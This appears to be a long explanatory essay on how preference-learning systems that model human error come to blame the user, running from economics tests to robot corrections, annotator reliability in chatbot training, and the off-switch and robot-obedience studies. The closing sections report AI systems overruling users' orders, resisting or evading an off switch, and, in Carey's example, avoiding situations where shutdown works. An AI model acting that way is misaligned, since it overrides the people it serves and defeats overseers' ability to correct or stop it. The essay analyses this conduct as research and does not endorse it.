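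The assistant can run a similar test without money by changing the menu. Suppose Ana takes soup on 70% of evenings when the alternative is cake, and on 60% when it is salad. Soup must then beat both dishes on at least 30% of evenings, because 70 and 60 add up to 30 more than 100. If she takes soup only 20% of the time when all three are on offer, errors with the same distribution across menus can't explain her choices, whatever shape that distribution has. Tests of this type go back to work by Block and Marschak in 1960, and Haile and colleagues extend them from single choosers to certain games.

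Passing this test would support the model but wouldn't show which dish Ana prefers on average, because the modeller could still assume that the errors include a rare, enormous aversion to cake without changing any of her choices. The offer of money is more informative because it measures how large the aversion is.

Holding errors fixed across decisions is also a substantial assumption. Goeree and colleagues remark that people would rarely make a 25-cent mistake when pennies are at stake, but often would when hundreds of dollars are. Haile and colleagues found that experimenters typically estimated a new noise level for each version of a game, so their tests lost much of the power that the assumption provides.

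More detailed data do not remove the problem by themselves. Psychologists often record how long people take to choose, and explain both the choice and the delay with models in which support for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold. Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, proved that two leading models of this kind can match every possible pattern of choices and response times if the speed of the build-up may vary from trial to trial in any way. As with QRE, the predictions come from assumptions about the shape of the variation, such as that it follows a bell curve. Researchers tend to treat these assumptions as technical details.

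### What happened when economists tested the noise

Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, built a test that assumes no particular error distribution, only that the distribution stays the same across games. With two options, the test checks that people do not choose an option less often when its payoff advantage grows. With more options, the test becomes a set of inequalities over cycles of games.

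In the experiment, 96 students played card-matching games with three choices and varying payoffs. Their pooled data clearly failed the test, with a statistic of 68.2 against a threshold of 30.0. When each student's data were tested separately, only 29 of the 96 sets failed at the 5% level. The version published in 2019 also reports rejection for the group but not for over half of the individuals.

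This is partly because people differ. The pooled test assumes that everyone's errors follow one distribution, so a mixed group can fail it even if each member would pass alone. A system that fits a single noise model to many people's choices makes the same assumption.

The individual results are weaker evidence for the model than they look. About five of the 96 would be expected to fail by chance alone, but 29 failed. The other 67 made only 40 choices each, whereas Melo and colleagues used at least 1,000 in the simulations that showed their test detects violations. Many of the 67 may have passed because they made too few choices for the test to detect a violation.

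Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie collected more choices per person for their Bank of Canada working paper, *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2024). They had 100 participants in Vienna each play 200 rounds of matching pennies, with payoffs that changed every round. Assuming logit errors and utility that is linear in money, they rejected quantal response equilibrium for 70% of participants. This fell to about 50% when they relaxed one assumption and to 30% when they relaxed both. On the pooled data, they rejected every version of the model.

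A looser model is harder to reject even when it is wrong, so the fall from 70% to 30% does not by itself show that the looser model is better. But two other results suggest that the looser assumptions are also more accurate. In one set of simulated data, players followed the model but had curved utility, and a test that assumed linear utility wrongly rejected the model 36% of the time instead of 5%. In the real data, the versions with flexible errors best predicted the choices of participants whose data Hoelzemann and colleagues had held back.

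The flexible version also showed that participants overvalued whichever action was at the top of the screen by about €3. The usual version rules out such a bias by assuming that errors average zero. Hoelzemann and colleagues could measure the bias because they knew how much money each action paid. They could call it an error, rather than a liking for the top row, because their model assumes that players care only about their own money.

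### A deadline that fits any amount of present bias

The standard model of present bias is a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies all costs and benefits after today by a factor b. If b is 1, there is no bias, and if b is 0.5, tomorrow's count half as much as today's. Economists write this factor as β, but here β already stands for the rationality coefficient.

Leaving a task until the last minute may reflect present bias, but it can also be sensible, because tomorrow may be more convenient. Suppose Ana has two days to return a faulty kettle, or she will lose a €100 refund. Each day has a 20% chance of being good, 40% of being ordinary and 40% of being bad, and the hassle of the trip depends on which it is.

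| | No bias (b = 1) | Strong bias (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hassle on a good day | €10 | €10 |
| Hassle on an ordinary day | €80 | €40 |
| Hassle on a bad day | €120 | €120 |
| How costly waiting seems on day 1 | €74 | €29 |
| How costly losing the refund seems on day 2 | €100 | €50 |
| Chance that she goes on day 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that she goes on day 2, if she hasn't yet | 60% | 60% |

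Without bias, waiting on the first day costs Ana 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 = €74 on average, where the last term is the refund she loses if the second day is bad. So she goes on the first day only if it is good. With strong bias, the same sum with €40 in place of €80 gives €58, which she counts at half, or €29, so she again goes only if the day is good. On the second day, she goes unless the day is bad, with or without the bias. Someone who saw only when she returned things could not tell whether she was biased, even after many purchases.

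*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) proves the general result. The completion rate is the chance that a person does the task on a given day if they haven't done it yet. If the completion rates are between 0 and 1 and stay level or rise towards the deadline, then for any value of b and any long-run discount factor below 1, some distribution of costs and benefits that is the same every day reproduces the rates exactly. The proof covers both people who foresee their future bias perfectly and people who don't foresee it at all.

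The model is still falsifiable. As the deadline approaches, there are fewer chances of a better day, so the person has less to gain by waiting and the completion rate cannot fall. A falling rate would refute the model for every value of b. A rising rate is no evidence for any particular value, so the data could refute the model as a whole but not its claim about Ana's bias.

Even the refutation requires data on one person or on people who are all alike. Suppose half of a group do a task immediately and the other half do it on the last of three days. Among those who haven't yet done the task, the daily completion rates are 50%, 0% and 100%, although no individual's rate ever falls. If the distribution of costs is also allowed to change from day to day, the model fits any pattern.

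Researchers usually estimate present bias by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs and benefits. Heidhues and Strack show how much this assumption matters with an imaginary person who has no present bias (b = 1) and five days to finish a task. The analyst knows the exact completion rates, the long-run discount factor, and the mean and variance of the distribution, but has to guess its shape, which is actually uniform. Under each of four standard guesses, the analyst wrongly infers present bias, with estimates of b between 0.56 and 0.82. Several of the guesses fit so closely that the analyst wouldn't detect the error in a dataset of normal size.

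### When people change their plans

Changes of plan look like better evidence. In a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% chose one when they could revise their choice on the day. Economists have often taken such one-sided changes as proof that people are time-inconsistent, meaning they would abandon a plan even if they had learned nothing new.

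Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, reproduce these figures with people whose preferences are consistent. On the day, each person has an 80% chance of liking the unhealthy snack better by 1 point and a 20% chance of feeling overfull and liking it less by 5 points. The unhealthy snack is worse by 0.2 points on average, so people who don't yet know how they will feel choose the healthy one. If 38% of people don't know in advance, 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. Everyone who switches changes to the unhealthy snack.

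As with the −108 in Ana's error, a rare but strong aversion outweighs a frequent mild liking. Almost the same explanation works for Ana. If she ordered salad every Monday for Friday and then ate cake on 80% of Fridays, her salad order could have been a sensible precaution and none of the cakes a mistake. An assistant that held her to the salad would make her worse off on most Fridays, and one that always served cake would occasionally make her miserable. She would do best if the assistant let her decide on the day.

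Strack and Taubinsky prove that this explanation is almost always available. Their main theorem covers a choice between two snacks, as well as options on a single scale, such as how much of a job to do today, where each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. If the researcher observes the complete advance ranking, the data contradict time consistency only if people preferred one option in advance and then, on the day, preferred the other with probability one. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind that has found such a pattern. The shift towards less healthy food in Sadoff and colleagues' grocery experiment therefore does not prove inconsistency, because the customers had a week to find out what they felt like eating.

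Estimates of the size of the bias are just as fragile. In another example, someone plans to do half of a job in the first of two periods but on average does 45%. Strack and Taubinsky try 14 sets of assumptions about how hard the work is and what the person learns along the way. All 14 fit the data perfectly, but they give values of b from 0.15 to 8.17, where anything above 1 means giving the future too much weight. Some of these assumptions are more natural than others, but we can't tell from the data which are right.

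None of this is evidence that people are consistent. Present bias may well be common, and Heidhues and Strack say it could be a major reason people finish tasks at the last minute.

### Data that can reveal present bias

Economists often identify time preferences with an exclusion restriction, an assumption that some factor affects one part of a decision but not another. For example, a larger refund for the kettle changes what Ana stands to lose later but not the hassle of going today. If she goes much earlier when the refund is larger, the future evidently matters to her. In dynamic models, economists usually combine such restrictions with a known shape for the noise. Heidhues and Strack cite a proof by Martinez and colleagues, who studied tax filing, that the timing of choices identifies b if the noise is logistic with a known variance, the long-run discount factor is known, and people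 don't foresee their bias. Heidhues and Strack's own deadline model already includes the usual exclusion restrictions, but without a known shape for the noise it still leaves b undetermined.

Asking people how much they would pay can replace some of these assumptions. Heidhues and Strack consider an analyst who also learns, each day, how much the person would pay to be able to continue the task rather than have it end. In their example, the person has no bias and the analyst knows the long-run discount factor. Five days of answers are consistent with any b from 0.82 to 1.28, but twenty days determine b closely.

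Strack and Taubinsky identify another method, which is to measure choices against something whose value to the person does not change between choices, such as money in the distant future. Suppose the assistant asks Ana on Monday how much she would want to be paid next year for going without cake on Friday, and asks again on Friday. Her Friday answer will depend on her mood, but over many weeks the moods average out. If she is consistent, her Monday price should equal the average of her Friday prices. If she asks for €4 on Mondays and an average of €5 on Fridays, cake counts for more when it is in front of her, and b is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The calculation fails if what she learns during the week also changes how much she expects to need the money next year.

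## How does a learner come to blame the user?

A learner comes to blame the user when it starts out more certain of what the user wants than of how well they choose. When the user then acts against those presumed wants, the learner lowers its estimate of how well they choose and mostly keeps its view of what they want. Correctly applying Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, leads to this result, as the example of Ana's ten dinners shows.

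### Eight cakes and three assistants

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Suppose the assistant starts 99% sure that Ana prefers salad, or odds of 99 to 1. It uses the noisy-choice rule with β fixed at 2 and a one-point gap between the dishes, so it expects her to choose the dish she prefers on 88% of evenings.

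Each cake choice is then e², or about 7.4, times as probable if she prefers cake than if she prefers salad, and the reverse holds for each salad choice. Her two salads offset two of her eight cakes, and the other six favour cake by e¹², or about 163,000 to 1. This outweighs the initial odds of 99 to 1 for salad, so the learner's probability that she prefers salad falls to 0.06%.

Another assistant estimates Ana's reliability along with her preference, using the reliability that best fits her choices under each hypothesis. If she prefers cake, the best fit is 80%, which gives her ten dinners a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067. If she prefers salad, the rule can't give cake more than an even chance, so the best fit is 50%, which gives a probability of 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098. The evidence now favours cake by only about 7 to 1, and the assistant's belief in salad stays above 93%. To the assistant,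 Ana now seems to like salad but choose her dinner at random.

Picking the best-fitting noise level tilts the result towards salad. A more orthodox Bayesian learner would average over all the noise levels. If every reliability from 50% to 100% is equally likely at the start, the evidence favours cake by about 30 to 1 and the belief in salad falls to 77%. This learner would still think the user prefers salad after seeing them choose cake eight times out of ten.

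However, the learner cannot keep attributing contrary choices to randomness indefinitely. After the user chooses cake on 80 of 100 evenings, the evidence favours cake by more than 200 million to 1, even at the noise level that best fits a preference for salad. At that rate, the learner's belief that the user prefers salad falls below a half after about 24 evenings, compared with about four if it treats the user's reliability as fixed.

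A third assistant allows for temptation. It assumes that 5% of people who prefer salad are tempted so strongly that they take cake on 80% of evenings, while the rest take salad on 88%. It also expects people who prefer cake to take it on 80% of evenings. Its starting beliefs are therefore 94.05% for an untempted salad-lover, 4.95% for a tempted one and 1% for a cake-lover. Seeing the user take cake on eight evenings in ten nearly rules out the untempted salad-lover. The assistant expects the same choices from a tempted salad-lover as from a cake-lover, so the odds between them stay at 4.95 to 1, and its belief that the user prefers salad settles at 83%.

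| Evenings so far | Cakes | Belief in salad: reliability fixed at 88% | Belief in salad: best-fitting noise | Belief in salad: possible temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 97% | 84% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.06% | 93.5% | 83% |
| 25 | 20 | under 0.01% | 44% | 83% |
| 100 | 80 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 83% |

The assistant that allows for temptation never drops its belief that the user prefers salad below 83%, whatever the sequence of dinners. Cakes leave the belief at 83%, and enough salads raise it again. Somebody who compared the assistants after ten evenings would probably think, wrongly, that this one is more open to evidence than the one that allows for noise.

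The figure of 83% comes almost entirely from the starting beliefs. If the designer had put the share of tempted salad-lovers at 1%, the belief would have settled near 50%, and at 20%, near 95%. The inference is still rational. If the starting beliefs are accurate, then among many people who eat like Ana, 83% really do prefer salad, but the assistant can never learn from their dinners which people are in the other 17%.

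Correction is blocked only when the two predictions match. If temptation led people who prefer salad to take cake on only 70% of evenings, and Ana kept taking it on 80%, the assistant's belief that she prefers salad would fall to 50% after about 60 evenings and to 1% after about 240. But an assistant that estimates the strength of the temptation from her dinners will make the predictions match. A systematic bias that matches the behaviour can therefore prevent correction permanently, whereas noise only delays it.

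### A robot arm that discounts a push

The clearest working example of a machine that estimates preferences and reliability together is a robot arm that carries a cup. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) let people correct the arm by pushing it as it moved. The arm plans its path by minimising a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height above the table, and revises the weights after a push.

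This goes wrong when the person cares about something not on the robot's list of features. In one of their examples, a woman pushes the robot's arm to keep it away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but the push happens to bring the cup nearer the table. An ordinary learner concludes that she wants the cup low and moves it closer to the table from then on.

Bobu and colleagues model the push with the noisy-choice rule, using costs in place of rewards:

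P(push) is proportional to exp(−β × (cost of the resulting path + effort of the push))

Ideally, the robot would hold a joint belief about the weights and β and update both with Bayes' rule after every push. If β is zero, every push is equally probable whatever the weights are, so a push gives no information about them. A robot that believes β is very low therefore keeps the weights it already had.

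Updating the joint belief takes too long while the arm is moving, so they used a shortcut. The robot looks at how the push changed the features it knows about, and works out the gentlest push that would have changed them in the same way. It then estimates

β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent and k is the number of dimensions of the push, one for each joint. For example, let k be 7 and let the gentlest way of lowering the cup have a squared size of 3. Someone who pushes almost straight down, with a squared size of 4, gets a β of 3.5. Someone who pushes mostly sideways, with a squared size of 10, gets 0.5. The sideways push was a poor way of lowering the cup, so the person was probably trying to do something else.

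The robot compares this estimate with earlier pushes whose purpose the experimenters knew, and derives a weight q between 0 and 1 for how likely the push is to concern a feature on its list. The update is then

new weights = old weights − α × q × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. Ordinary learners behave as if q were always 1. When q is near zero, the robot learns almost nothing from the push.

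To test the estimate of β, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, they calculated what β would have been if the robot's model had included some features and not others. It was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). When the model left that feature out, β was close to zero, but the pushes still changed the features it did include, which is how an ordinary learner learns the wrong preferences. The difference in β holds only on average, because a clumsy push about a feature in the model also gets a low β, and the values for such features varied widely.

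In a later user study, 12 participants corrected a robot that learned as it went. In two of the four tasks, the feature that needed correcting was missing from the robot's model. Regret, measured as the gap between the features of the ideal path and those of the actual one, was lower overall when β was estimated than when it was fixed (F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058). The advantage came from the tasks with the missing feature (p = 0.001), and the two methods performed alike on the others (p = 0.9991).

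Participants also reported having to correct fewer things the robot had wrongly learned. They did not find that it completed the task better or understood them better, which is unsurprising, since a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle still learns nothing about the angle the person wants.

### Erratic people and incomplete lists of goals

A low β has at least two possible causes. The person may be erratic, or the robot's list of possible goals may be incomplete. Suppose Ana takes cake on exactly the evenings when her sister visits, which is half of them. An assistant whose model includes only the dishes will estimate a β of zero, the same as it would for someone who chose by tossing a coin.

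Bobu and colleagues choose the explanation that faults the robot, although their earlier terms suggested a fault in the person. In 2018 they called β the rationality coefficient and described their method as detecting irrationality. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) renamed the same quantity "situational confidence", meaning how far the robot should trust its own interpretation of what the person did, with little change to the mathematics. In their experiments they could justify faulting the robot because they had told participants what to correct and knew which features the robot lacked. Outside a laboratory, the robot would need some other reason to prefer this explanation, such as evidence about how the same person behaves when their goal is known.

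The 2020 work extends the method to demonstrations, in which people guide the arm through the whole movement. Here Bobu and colleagues could compute the full joint belief over 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They first had to fix the overall size of the weights, because values of β would otherwise not be comparable.

Twelve people moved a cup from a shelf to a table while keeping it away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it spread probability over all the weights and the lowest values of β.

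The robot did less well in two further cases. In one, the starting position was different, and some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot's formula for closeness rewarded dropping the cup to table height at once. Most people lowered it gradually, so they looked unreliable even though the robot's model included this goal. The robot identified the goal clearly only when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

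So the robot may have misunderstood the person even when β is high, and its list of goals may be complete even when β is low. Bobu and colleagues concede that a missing goal can look like slight noise, especially when the robot's list of goals is so long and flexible that one of them nearly always fits. They expect a larger and more varied set of inputs to help, because a wrong goal is unlikely to fit all of them. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an incomplete list of goals from a wrong model of how people choose.

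That last limit matters for Ana because the assistant that allows for temptation correctly predicts that she chooses cake 80% of the time, so its model shows no poor fit. A warning based on low β would catch the assistant that models her choices as coin tosses, but it would miss the one that allows for temptation, whose error is more lasting.

### Newer robots ask for more information

Recent work in robotics relies less on a single measure of reliability. The follow-up *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* lets people teach the robot a feature it lacks. To show that the arm should not pass over a laptop, they start the arm above the laptop and move it away a few times. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends this method by also letting them move the laptop instead. The robot's motion then stays the same, so what they are trying to convey can only concern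 the object that moved.

Other methods give each feature its own β, because someone may watch the cup's height carefully and forget about the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks for extra demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. It assumes the person's goals are the same in both sets of demonstrations but allows their attention to differ. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the idea to questions about which of two movements a person prefers, and sets β to zero for any feature it expects the person to ignore.

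In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot sets its assumption about the person's attention before it asks a question, so it can't explain away a contrary answer by deciding afterwards that they weren't paying attention. The assumption may still be wrong.

According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for inferring rewards still require the designer to choose β, and estimating it together with the rewards is a direction for future work. Like the assistant with the fixed 88%, systems with a fixed β quickly correct a mistaken estimate of preferences, but a wrong β can distort what they learn.

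### Reliability scores for the people who train chatbots

Chatbot developers collect comparisons from many annotators, some of whom are careless or misunderstand the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes giving each annotator their own β as a common way to model reliability or expertise. Several recent methods estimate which labels to believe, then give the others less weight, discard them or reverse them.

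Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that each comparison has a true answer, free of noise, and that an annotator reports it with probability η. If the chatbot's current model gives the annotator's choice a probability of p, the probability that the label is correct is

w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

Training gives the label weight w and the opposite label weight 1 − w. The annotator's new η is the average w of their labels, and the cycle repeats.

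Suppose an annotator with an η of 80% keeps choosing answers to which the model gives a probability of 10%. By the formula, each label has a 31% chance of being correct, and this becomes the annotator's new reliability. If the model stays the same, reliability falls to 5% in the next round and below 1% in the one after. By then, training treats almost everything the annotator chose as evidence for the opposite. In practice the model changes too, and Cao and colleagues update reliability gradually, but the annotator's score still depends on agreement with a model that may be wrong.

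The method improved win rates by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a chatbot's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. Cao and colleagues also prove that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability under idealised conditions. One condition is that the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences, which is the goal of the training.

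When there are many annotators, other people's labels can keep the model from drifting towards its own first guess. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use this more directly in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They take comparisons that several annotators voted on, and alternate between estimating the true preference behind each set of votes and estimating how often each annotator reports it. Annotators who are estimated to report it more often get more weight. Ana's assistant has no other annotators, and their votes would be poor evidence about her taste anyway.

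In one dataset, with 227 annotators, the average reliability was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores below 0.4 went mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons, which left the method little data for judging their reliability. The method also classified 29% of comparisons as ties, up from 12% under a simple vote, and dropped them from training.

Most benchmark results improved, though a few fell slightly. With one base model and training method, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. These gains are weak evidence that the scores measure how reliable people are, because performance also mostly improved when the scores did not belong to individual people. A second dataset did not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues scored each position in the list of annotations as if it were a person. They found systematic differences between the positions,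 which may explain the gain.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison its own reliability. Training uses the label as given when this value is 1, ignores it at ½, and reverses it at 0. The model could therefore treat any label that contradicts it as an error. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it can learn preferences only by assuming that most labels are reliable.

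The problem of the contrary Ana recurs here on a large scale. Reversing every preference in the model and replacing every reliability w with 1 − w leaves the labels exactly as probable as before. The method excludes this reversed solution by penalising distrust of labels and by starting with every label treated as correct. Luo and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, the method finds the right preferences if the initial fit points in the correct direction.

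They also prove a limit on what one label can reveal. If true preferences would lead people to pick the better answer 88% of the time, a judge who knew those preferences and considered reversed and faithful labels equally likely would still be wrong about 12% of the time when guessing whether a label had been reversed. Within such limits the method performs well, and its win rate did not fall as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 30%. But those experiments test recovery from flipped labels, and an annotator with unusual tastes may produce the same pattern of labels.

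### When the learner suspects only one of the answers

Some systems use outside knowledge about human error. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model estimates how likely it is that a known cognitive bias produced the annotator's choice, and training lowers β for that comparison accordingly. The estimate depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so two people who answer the same question differently can receive different values of β.

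In Ana's case, this can reverse which preference the evidence supports. Suppose the language model attributes her cake choices to temptation, and so gives each cake a β of 0.1 and each salad a β of 1. If the dish she prefers is worth one point more to her than the other, eight cakes favour a preference for cake by e^0.8, or 2.2 to 1, and two salads favour a preference for salad by e², or 7.4 to 1. Eight cakes and two salads therefore count as evidence for salad, by 3.3 to 1. That isn't absurd, since resisting a strong temptation may reveal more about a person than giving in to it, but it depends on the model being right to treat cake as the temptation.

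The published tests avoid this difficulty by using questions for which the researchers already had a better answer and a biased one. The researchers built training data in which the biased answer was preferred three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, a chatbot trained with a fixed β gave the better answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for one trained with the adjusted β.

The benefit depended heavily on how well the language model recognised each bias. The share of better answers rose by over 80 percentage points where the model was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point where it was right less than 55% of the time. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism, and defend the method by arguing that it intervenes only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. This defence is much stronger when the method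 corrects errors about probability than when it overrides a preference for certain desserts.

Disagreement between annotators raises a similar problem. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should try to remove disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, but record disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experiences. A reliability score that rewards agreement penalises both kinds.

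Consistency seems a fairer test, because it compares people with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found considerable inconsistency in two datasets. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ratings like these may not express any preference, so a learner that attributes them to noise around a true preference assumes without justification that one exists.

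However, removing the inconsistent annotators also changed the group's apparent views. In the dataset on harmful prompts, the more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

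## What does a system do with a user it believes is mistaken?

The system follows the user's instruction if it expects that to turn out better for them than the alternative, and otherwise overrules them. It bases this comparison on its own estimates of what the user wants and how reliably they choose, so an error in those estimates can cause a wrong action as well as a wrong belief. Never overruling users also has drawbacks, because people make mistakes and some of them are dangerous.

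### How much an order counts

Suppose Ana orders cake and her assistant considers sending salad instead. The swap is worth +1 to her if she prefers salad and −1 if she prefers cake, and following her order counts as 0. Before she ordered, the assistant was 80% sure that she prefers salad. Let r be its estimate of how often she orders the dish she prefers. Bayes' rule then gives

P(prefers salad, given that she ordered cake) = 0.8 × (1 − r) / (0.8 × (1 − r) + 0.2 × r)

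If r is 90%, this comes to 31%. The swap is worth 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38 on average, so the assistant sends the cake. If r is 70%, this comes to 63%, the swap is worth +0.26, and the assistant overrules her. With these stakes, the assistant obeys her order only if r is above 80%, its initial confidence.

Ana can object by repeating the order. The table is based on the assumption that the assistant treats the repetition as new evidence, as reliable as the first order.

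| Estimated reliability | Belief in salad after one order for cake | Belief in salad after a second | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 5% | Sends cake at once |
| 70% | 63% | 42% | Sends cake only if she insists |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | Sends salad however often she objects |
| 40% | 86% | 90% | Sends salad, more confidently each time |

An assistant that has attributed enough of her past choices to error can end up in the lower rows. Even in the 70% row, it may discount her second order if it thinks she is insisting because of the same temptation that made her ask for cake.

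Unequal stakes can justify overruling someone who is probably right. If stopping a real mistake saves 100 points and blocking a sound choice loses 1, the assistant should step in whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1%. That is sensible if the cake might contain something Ana is allergic to. But an assistant that overestimates the harm will overrule her even if it rates her as very reliable.

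### Whether to ask first

The assistant also has to decide whether to give Ana a chance to object. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is.

If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting without it. Waiting is strictly better whenever the plan could turn out either good or bad, even if the robot is almost certain that it is good, because the person will block only bad plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as a reason to build machines that are uncertain about their goals.

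If Ana is fallible, whether the assistant asks her first depends on how often she is right. Swapping her cake for salad without asking is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If the assistant asks and accepts her answer, she allows a good swap with probability r and a bad one with probability 1 − r. Asking is therefore worth 0.8r − 0.2(1 − r), or r − 0.2, which is more than 0.6 only if r is above 80%, the same threshold as before. If r is 70%, asking is worth 0.5, so the assistant makes the swap without telling her.

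When the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the general formula is

gain from waiting = σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × P(correction)

Sensitivity is how much more likely the person becomes, on average, to allow a plan as its value rises. P(correction) is the chance that the person reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the person's answers were random.

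If the robot is certain of the plan's value, σ² is zero and it will wait only for a perfectly rational person. If it treats the person's answers as unrelated to the plan's value, sensitivity is zero and it gains nothing by waiting. An assistant that explains away Ana's choices moves towards both conditions, because it stays confident about what she wants while losing confidence in her judgement.

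Sometimes a system is right not to defer to a user it believes is mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. They also warn against making robots more uncertain about what users want than the evidence warrants, since such robots accept correction more readily but do less for their users.

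### When disobedience pays

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) has the robot learn from the person's orders. In each round, a person who follows the noisy-choice rule orders one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The robot describes each action by a list of features and estimates how much the person cares about each feature.

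If the robot's model is right, acting on its best estimate of what the person wants does at least as well on average as obeying every order, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. The person's mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders, so the robot eventually learns what they want more accurately than it could from any single order. By then it obeys only the orders that are best for the person. Less rational people eventually gain more from such a robot, but the gain takes longer because their orders carry less information.

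The argument for overruling real mistakes is strong. Milli and colleagues write that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

The argument fails when the robot's model of what the person cares about is wrong. In simulations with ten actions, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but eventually gained the full benefit.

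Suppose a restaurant offers small, medium and large portions, and size is the only feature in the assistant's model. The assistant can conclude that Ana likes more food or that she likes less, but neither makes the medium portion her best choice, so it will treat every order for one as a mistake. Adding another feature, such as closeness to her usual portion, would let it accept that she wants the medium. An assistant therefore becomes more obedient as it models more of what people want, but modelling more of their errors gives it more reasons to disobey.

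Milli and colleagues favour a robot that uses maximum likelihood, meaning it picks the reward function that makes the orders most probable and ignores any prior belief. With a suitable limit on the size of its estimates, the robot obeys the first order whenever some reward function in its model makes that order the best choice. A wrong value of β only rescales the estimated rewards, so it doesn't affect the robot's actions. In Ana's case, the robot would send the cake whether r was 90% or 70%, because it has no prior belief in favour of salad to weigh against her order.

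They also propose a way to detect a bad model early. For the first ten rounds, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have chosen the same action after hearing that order alone. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always agree. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, so it obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

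The test would be hard to use on an assistant that takes into account that Ana may be tempted. Such an assistant should disagree with some of her orders even if its model is right, so disagreement could mean either that she is tempted or that the model is wrong.

### When the model is broken

An off switch matters most when something has gone wrong with the robot, and Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the guarantees no longer hold in that case. Both of the previous studies are based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where a robot and a person share a goal that only the person knows.

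In Carey's basic example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so that it counts the −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which loses 2.5 points on average. Since the person can never gain more than 2 points in the remaining cases, the robot is not worth having, whatever orders the person gives.

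Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot decides whether to respond to it, because the robot always calculates that carrying on is better. If the designers hard-wire it to stop on command, the robot becomes worth 0.9 points on average. But a robot with the error will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can.

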